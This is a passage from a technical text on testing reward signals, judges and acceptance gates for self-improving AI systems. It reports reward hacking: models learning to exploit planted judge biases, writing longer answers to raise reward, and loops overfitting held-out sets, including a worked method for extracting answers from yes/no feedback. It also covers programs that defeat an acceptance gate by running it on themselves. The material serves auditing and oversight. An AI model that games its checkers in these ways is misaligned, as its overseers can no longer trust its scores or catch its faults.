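*Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) uses "cost detectability" for a different property. It assumes that a small cost at any step means the system is close to its target state. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (2024) assumes that the cost contains enough information about the state that a low total cost implies stability.

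These assumptions rule out cases such as a plant with two variables, one of which grows as e^t, where the cost measures only the other variable and the control effort. A controller can then reduce the cost to zero while the plant diverges. Checking for this requires knowing how the plant's variables affect one another, whereas Wang and colleagues' condition applies to any plant.

*When to stop value iteration* (2020) gives stability guarantees for value iteration that stops after a finite number of iterations, provided the stopping rule is suitable. It presents these guarantees as a foundation for reinforcement learning, since many methods build on value iteration through Q-learning. The guarantees assume a cost that already reflects the state properly, so they cannot reveal a faulty reward.

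*Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) combines learning with switching among controllers, some of which may be destabilising, when the plant and cost functions are unknown. Its algorithm keeps the recorded signals within a fixed multiple of the inputs, plus a constant, throughout the run. The algorithm's average performance approaches that of the best stabilising controller in the set. In simulated quadrotor flights, the paper compares the algorithm with a switching method based on falsification.

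*Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate* (2024) extends this kind of learning to plants that change a limited number of times, by resetting what the algorithm has learned about each controller after a change.

Perkins and Barto (2003) ensure safety through the design of the controllers, not through the reward. They design a set of controllers in advance so that any sequence of switches between them is safe, then let a reinforcement learner choose among them. A faulty reward could still lead the learner to poor choices, but they would not be unsafe. This worked in four simulated control problems, but the designer needs to know enough about the plant to construct such a set.

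*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) lets a learned policy act until its own value estimates indicate that a fallback policy should take over. The fallback guarantees that the goal is reached. When a program uses value estimates to choose between several learned policies, even small measurement noise can make it switch rapidly back and forth. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (de Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) prevents this by requiring a minimum time between switches, which serves the same purpose as the margin in hysteresis switching.

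Extending the 2005 theorem to language models would be difficult. A checker that gives a reward of 0 or 1 keeps the reward bounded whatever the model does, so a bounded reward is not evidence that the feedback loop is stable. The theorem also concerns growth that is visible in the recorded signals, but when a checker accepts a wrong answer, the recorded reward is the same as for a correct one.

Language models also have no obvious equivalent of the fictitious reference. It would be the question that would have led a candidate model to give a recorded answer, but many questions can have the same answer, so the calculation has no unique result. A reward for a language model would therefore need to be tested differently, against answers of known quality.

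## Testing a reward signal before each update

A reward signal is safe to optimise only if it would fall when the system failed. Cost-detectability guarantees this for some controllers by proof. In most other loops, designers have to test for it, preferably before they adopt an update, because each adopted version produces the data for the next. A practical procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the checker's error rates against trusted labels, on outputs from the current version and the proposed one.
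2. Plant known faults and record which ones lower the score.
3. Evaluate the proposed version on separate data, or run it without letting its outputs take effect, and adopt it only if the improvement is too large to be chance.
4. Audit a sample of outputs after adoption, and go back to an earlier version if errors build up.

### Measuring the checker's error rates

A *trusted label* is a verdict from a source more reliable than the checker, such as a panel of experts, a formal proof or a real-world outcome. Suppose auditors collect 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs, and the checker accepts 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Its J is then 0.60, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08. If the system is right 95% of the time, auditors have to label about 4,000 outputs to find 200 wrong ones.

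Rare faults need large samples too. If a fault occurs in a share p of outputs, a random sample of n outputs misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

so auditors need about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault present in 0.1% of them. A sample of 300 would miss it 74% of the time. A single case helps only if the auditors recognise it as something new. If 1% of outputs contain ordinary errors, a sample of 3,000 has about 30 of those, and three more would not stand out in the total.

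Auditors need to measure the proposed version separately because its errors may be harder for the checker to catch. In the following example, the checker accepts more of the proposed version's answers even though fewer of them are correct.

| | Current version | Proposed version |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10% | 30% |
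| All answers accepted | 58% | 60% |
| Accuracy estimated with the current version's error rates | 60% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy estimated with each version's own error rates | 60% | 50% |

The estimates use the formula accuracy = (share accepted − FPR) / J, where FPR is the false positive rate and J is the true positive rate minus the FPR. If an engineer applies the old error rates to the new version, a 10-point loss in accuracy looks like a 2.5-point gain.

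Gupta and Joshi describe a shift of this kind in training with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a judge marks one by one. A weak judge had a false positive rate of 10.3% on medical rubrics, measured against a panel of leading models. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that had been credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges working without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. Auditors therefore also need to check whether the criteria measure what the designers want.

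The audit should give the judge only the information it will have in the loop. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge with a reference answer only has to compare answers against it, while a judge without one has to work out for itself what a correct answer would be. It argues that a judge's ability to solve the problems limits how well it can evaluate answers without a reference. Good results from an audit with reference answers may therefore not carry over to a loop that has none.

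*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) tested judges on an agent's changes to a web page. When the agent judged its own changes, it accepted every harmful one. A stronger and more critical judge accepted 40% of the harmful changes and rejected 37.5% of the helpful ones, which gives a J of only 0.225. This judge approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean improvement, but the page had become bloated and its conversion rate fell. The paper attributes the remaining errors to the judge's lack of information about outcomes, not to leniency.

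Even the trusted labels can be wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained with judges that reasoned before deciding learned to write answers that were also overrated by the "gold" judge used to measure true quality. Where human raters disagree for good reasons, there may be no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that existing validation methods can then select a judge that performs up to 34% worse than the one that better methods select.

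Developers sometimes try to reduce the number of trusted labels they need by having a model judge a large number of outputs and using a few trusted labels to correct its verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. Auditing the newest models will therefore still require many trusted labels, since these models may be better than any available judge.

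### Why more samples cannot repair a biased judge

Collecting more verdicts reduces random error but not bias. Yang and colleagues cite a result of this kind from *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that build a library of reusable skills and retire those that perform badly. If the judge mistakes failures for successes above a certain rate, the statistics used to retire skills become too biased for additional samples to make retirement reliable.

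A simple retirement rule shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose an agent retires any skill whose judged success rate is below 50%, and one skill actually succeeds 30% of the time. If the judge reverses a share e of its verdicts at random, the skill's judged success rate is 30% + 0.4e. This stays below 50% as long as e is below 50%, so the agent will retire the skill once it has enough data.

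If the judge instead recognises every success but also passes a share f of failures, the judged success rate is 30% + 0.7f, which exceeds 50% once f is above about 29%. With f at 40%, the judged rate is 58%. After 100 uses, random variation in the verdicts still has about a 5% chance of putting the skill below the 50% limit. After 10,000 uses, that chance is practically zero, so more data makes the wrong decision more certain.

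*The Blind Curator* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect by adding errors to an exact reward in a report-writing task, with a further check on code generation. The agent could still retire skills when the errors were random in both directions, but too many false passes stopped it from doing so, however much data it had. The quality of its work fell only when these errors also hindered the creation of new skills. Otherwise, the failure did not show up in any overall score.

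Adding judges has a similar limit, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of a majority vote among judges whose errors are correlated. With five judges who are each right 80% of the time, the vote is right 94% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 82% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.5.

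Correlations between judges' errors can be even higher in practice. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. If their errors are equally large, averaging the two judges reduces the error variance by only about 15%. The scores of a checker that looked up outside evidence had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.20 for the average of three judges.

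Panels of judges from different model families share fewer errors, but the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes their independence as "real but partial". It also warns that adjusting a judge's confidence to match its accuracy does not remove the judge's preference for its own work, and only gives "a tighter interval around the wrong quantity".

### Planting known faults

Auditors plant a fault by taking an output they know is correct, damaging a copy in one specific way and scoring both. If the damaged copy scores as high as the original, the checker cannot detect that fault. They can draw on earlier failures to choose which faults to plant, such as an invented test result, a missing legal rule, an opening full of keywords or an empty answer.

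Planting faults lets auditors study rare ones without examining as many outputs. If the checker catches all 30 planted copies of a fault, auditors can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of similar ones. To collect 30 natural cases of a fault that occurs in 0.1% of outputs, they would have to examine about 30,000 outputs.

Auditors can also change a judge's input in ways that should not affect its verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested eight judges this way. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, and 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts from a group of stronger judges. Adding meaningless padding also affected the stronger judges less. These tests need no trusted labels, because any change in the verdict shows a fault in the judge.

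Zhang and colleagues recommend planting defects before deployment to test whether a judge's false-pass rate is above the threshold at which skill retirement fails. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a related practice at MagicSchool, an educational software company that uses 21 automatic evaluators to monitor its products. After making the evaluators less sensitive to reduce false alarms, the company used a pool of severe failures, which should always trigger an alarm, to check that they still caught the worst cases.

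MagicSchool also used panels of judges for critical cases, and stopped consulting a panel as soon as one judge passed the output. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but would be dangerous in a reward signal. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers independently, about 27% of wrong answers would pass. Optimisation could also favour outputs that satisfy the most lenient judge.

A checker's results on planted faults are weak evidence of how well it catches unknown ones. If it catches 8 out of 10 planted faults, it may still catch less than 80% of all faults, because the unknown ones may be harder to catch. The auditors planted faults they had already thought of, while the loop reinforces whatever faults the checker misses.

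*Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that revises its own reward. Each new version of the reward must correctly handle every stored case that the previous version got right, and the paper proves that the set of correctly handled cases can never shrink. The paper acknowledges that this proof does not cover cases the system never generated. A wrong reference label also becomes as permanent as a correct one. The paper recommends freezing the reward and testing it against independent labels.

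In other experiments, researchers plant faults in the judge to see whether models learn to exploit them during training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight planted biases. The trained models learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and the biases least connected with the task took longest to exploit. An auditing agent that did not know about the judge flagged all six runs in which a bias was exploited. This result is encouraging, but with only six runs it is compatible with a detection rate of about 61%.

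*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a more general limit on acceptance gates, which applies when a proposed program can run the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies. Such a program performs worse than the current version if the gate accepts it and better if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Randomising the gate's decisions does not help if its error rate must stay below one third in every case.

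The proof shows that no gate can judge every possible program correctly, but it does not establish how often a gate will misjudge ordinary ones. Hiding the gate from the system that proposes changes makes this kind of failure less likely. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), a study of 123 rounds of robot learning, the software's description of its gates influenced the proposals much more than the amount of reasoning did.

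### Evaluating the candidate before adoption

Many self-improving agents use a *greedy gate*, which accepts any version that scores higher than the current one on a fixed set of test cases. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) explains that harmful changes can pass such a gate because of random error or because the agent has adapted to the test cases. Early gains can then disappear in later rounds.

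Requiring a confidence bound reduces the first problem. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed a method that replaces a policy only when strong statistical evidence shows that the new one is better. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a version of this rule to train self-driving software, adopting a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is above the current policy's estimated performance.

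In the earlier example, a change makes a system worse by e and is measured with noise of standard deviation e. A greedy gate accepts 16% of such changes. A gate that requires a 95% lower bound above zero accepts only those that appear to help by at least 1.645e, or about 0.4% of them. But the stricter gate also rejects more good changes. If a change improves the system by e, the greedy gate accepts it 84% of the time and the stricter one 26%.

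With more test cases, the gate can detect smaller improvements. A gate that uses a 95% bound needs a separate set of about 6,500 test cases for each version to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in accuracy from about 70% to 72%. Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce this number considerably, because the difficulty of the cases then affects both scores equally.

Physical systems rarely allow so many trials. In the robot study, gates that relied on a handful of trials wrongly accepted some updates and wrongly rejected others. A gate that requires at least four successes in five trials, for example, accepts 19% of policies that succeed half the time and rejects 26% of those that succeed 80% of the time. Repeating identical trials does not help. For more than a dozen rounds, the robot's trials with a fridge and a cabinet gave the same results, so they provided no new information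 for the loop.

Engineers can sometimes evaluate a new policy without running it, by reweighting records of the old one. Suppose the old policy gave reply A 80% of the time and reply B 20% of the time, and A earned a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of 1. The new policy gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. Each recorded reward is multiplied by the reply's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, which is 0.25 for A and 4 for B. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 × 1 = 0.9, which is the average reward the new policy would earn.

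This method cannot evaluate replies that the old policy never gave, and those may include the new policy's worst mistakes. The weights also multiply over a sequence of actions. If the new policy makes each of 100 actions 1.1 times as likely as the old policy did, the weight of the whole sequence is about 13,800. A few records can therefore dominate the estimate.

Running the candidate without using its outputs, often called *shadow mode*, avoids both problems. The candidate receives the same inputs as the current version, and engineers record its outputs and can have experts label a sample. However, shadow mode cannot reveal failures that occur only when the outputs change later inputs. A controller in shadow mode responds to data produced by the controller in use, so a destabilising controller may look harmless, as in the earlier example with gains of 2 and 0.5. Agents that act on the world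 also need to be tested in a simulator or a small, reversible trial.

A confidence bound from one test is also not enough for a loop that tests hundreds of changes. A gate with a 5% error rate would accept about 5 of every 100 changes that had no effect. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* predicts that performance will rise steadily from round to round, but a 95% guarantee for each round does not extend to the whole sequence. One solution is to limit the total error rate across all rounds. If round r is allowed 5%/(r(r + 1)), the total never exceeds 5% however long the loop runs, but the tenth round is allowed only about 0.045%.

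*Anytime-valid* tests let engineers check the results after every case and stop when they like. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites recent work that applies them to self-improving agents. Such a test can be understood as a series of bets. The stake starts at 1 and changes only when one version succeeds on a case and the other fails. It is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version succeeds and by 0.5 if the old one does. If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the new version wins three-quarters of the cases on which only one version succeeds, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 23 such cases.

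Every method here controls only random error in the score, so a gate can accept a new version with high statistical confidence when that version is only better at satisfying a faulty checker. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, calibrated its checker with known correct and incorrect cases and used test cases that the agents could not see. A gate may also need criteria other than the score. The gate in *Infinity Machine* rejected a version that scored 0.944 against the current version's 0.927 because the new version cost twice as much to run. Both versions scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks, so those tasks could have revealed a decline but not an improvement.

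### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A *held-out set* is a group of test cases kept out of the optimisation process. The first score it gives is unbiased because nothing in the system depends on those cases yet. But if the score determines whether a change is kept, the next version depends partly on them. After many rounds, the loop can overfit to the set even without access to its questions or answers.

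Suppose a held-out set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A loop submits 1,000 sets of random answers and, after each submission, learns only whether more than half the answers were correct. It can then reverse every set that scored below half and take a majority vote on each question. After the reversals, each set agrees with the correct answers about 51.3% of the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 79%. If the loop instead saw the exact scores and kept the best set, that set would score about 55%. On new questions, the voting procedure would score 50%.

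Real loops do not usually exploit a test set so efficiently, but the example shows that even a yes-or-no verdict reveals something about the answers. Developers can slow the process by disclosing only the final decision, limiting the number of submissions and keeping a second held-out set for occasional checks. It also helps to use a different judge for the final results. Ren and colleagues warn that if developers use the same judge for the updates and the final results, the system will probably adapt to that judge's biases.

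Another option is to limit the system's complexity. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that, under standard assumptions, a self-modifying agent remains able to learn reliably from finite data only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the models it can reach. Without that limit, the agent could memorise the test cases. They propose accepting an update only if it improves the validation score and keeps complexity below a cap. In principle, this protects against errors from reusing the validation data, because the guarantee covers every model below the cap at once. For a large language model, however, a cap high enough to be practical would probably make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

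The most direct remedy is to use new cases. Yang and colleagues describe benchmarks that draw fresh questions from news, scientific papers and code. These benchmarks only reduce the problem, because new questions may still test old knowledge or reuse earlier problems. Automatically written questions can also be faulty. In one such benchmark, human reviewers found 10% of the samples unfaithful to their source or unanswerable.

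If the metric changes, the audit has to start again, because error rates measured for one version may not apply to the next. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose evaluation metrics evolve along with their skills.

### Monitoring with a cumulative sum

Some faults are too rare to notice before adoption and become common later. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control, detects small increases that persist. In each round, auditors label a fixed number of outputs and count those that the checker wrongly accepted. The test adds up the excess over the usual number:

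S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − k).

Here x(t) is the count in round t, μ is the usual count and k is an allowance for random variation. The sum starts at zero, and an alarm sounds when it exceeds a threshold h. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long run of good results does not delay the response to a new fault.

The count has to come from trusted labels, because the reward may rise while the system learns to exploit the checker.

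If a fault raises the average count by d per round, the delay before an alarm is roughly

h / (d − k).

Suppose auditors label 200 outputs per round and normally find errors in 1% of them, so μ is 2. With k = 0.7 and h = 7, false alarms occur about once every few hundred rounds. A new fault that affects a steady 1% of outputs adds 2 to the average count, so the delay is 7 / (2 − 0.7), or about five and a half rounds. Increases smaller than the allowance may go unnoticed for a long time. Auditors could shorten the delay by labelling twice as many outputs per round, which would double d.

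An alarm system that relies on an imperfect judge instead of trusted labels needs a very low false alarm rate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* reports that in a well-developed product, a false alarm rate of 1% produces far more false alarms than there are real failures. For example, if 0.1% of 100,000 outputs are faulty, there are 100 real failures, and a 1% false alarm rate on the other 99,900 outputs gives 999 false alarms. Even if the judge catches every real failure, only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

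### Detection delay and the speed of the loop

A monitor is useful only if it detects a fault before the fault spreads widely. Suppose a fault affects 0.1% of outputs at first and that share doubles each round. The table shows the results of the same cumulative-sum test for this fault, using the average count in each round.

| Round | Share of outputs with the fault | Average errors in 200 outputs | Cumulative sum |
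|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 8.4 | 9.2 (alarm) |
| 7 | 12.8% | 27.6 | – |
| 9 | 51.2% | 104 | – |

The fault reaches half of all outputs after about nine rounds, so detection and rollback together must take fewer than nine. Here the alarm comes in round 5, although random variation could make it a round earlier or later. If labelling takes two rounds, the engineers find out in round 7, when the fault affects about 13% of outputs, but if it takes four, they find out in round 9, when it affects about half. Auditing only every third round would delay the alarm to between rounds 6 and 8, depending on which rounds the auditors chose.

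Going back one version would not remove the fault, because the version from round 4 already has it in 1.6% of outputs. The engineers need a version from before round 0, so they have to keep several earlier versions. They also have to keep the data, memory and instructions that belonged to each, because any of these could bring the fault back.

The planted judge biases that Gupta and Joshi describe suggest that a real loop can go wrong quickly, since the models exploited the first of them after only 68 training steps. A monitor that needs five audits to raise an alarm would have to audit at least every 13 steps to raise it by then. If trusted labels take too long to collect, developers can slow the loop, for example by pausing after a fixed number of steps until the labels arrive.

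### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Testing each reward model in a full training run is expensive, so developers often choose one by its score on a benchmark of answers with known preferences. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), these scores strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. The scores alone were a weaker guide to reinforcement learning, where results also depended on whether the reward model and the model being trained came from the same family.

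The difference makes sense because best-of-n sampling chooses among answers that the unchanged language model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model and can lead it to write answers unlike any in the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* also cites work by Razin and colleagues, who found that training depends on the spread of a reward model's scores as well as on the model's accuracy. A reward model that ranks answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores may provide little guidance.

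*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of responses to difficult prompts, and that their vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. Models trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The larger reward model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but made less than 1% difference on programming.

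Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that used a checklist and was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but trained better language models. RewardBench measures average accuracy on a fixed set of answers, while the result of training depends more on whether the model can find the judge's mistakes and repeatedly exploit them.

A benchmark may better predict results after training if it tests a reward model's reasons as well as its verdicts. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. The share of correct choices was only weakly related to results after training. A score that also counted the explanation correlated at 0.947 with those results on one benchmark, HelpSteer3, and predicted them better than plain accuracy on the others. A reward model that chooses correctly for a bad reason, such as an answer's length, will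 probably fail once training changes the answers. The paper also proposes training reward models to give better explanations, so independent tests of the new score would be valuable.

Accurate scoring may not be enough, even when a model learns from its own judgments. *S3Gym* (2026) had language models play games and judge their own moves. Models that judged more accurately between two evaluations did not reliably improve more at the second one, because they also had to turn the feedback into better strategies. Benchmark results are most useful for rejecting poor reward models and choosing among finished answers. Before a long training run, a short trial with trusted labels on outputs from the model to be trained gives more direct evidence about how the reward will behave.
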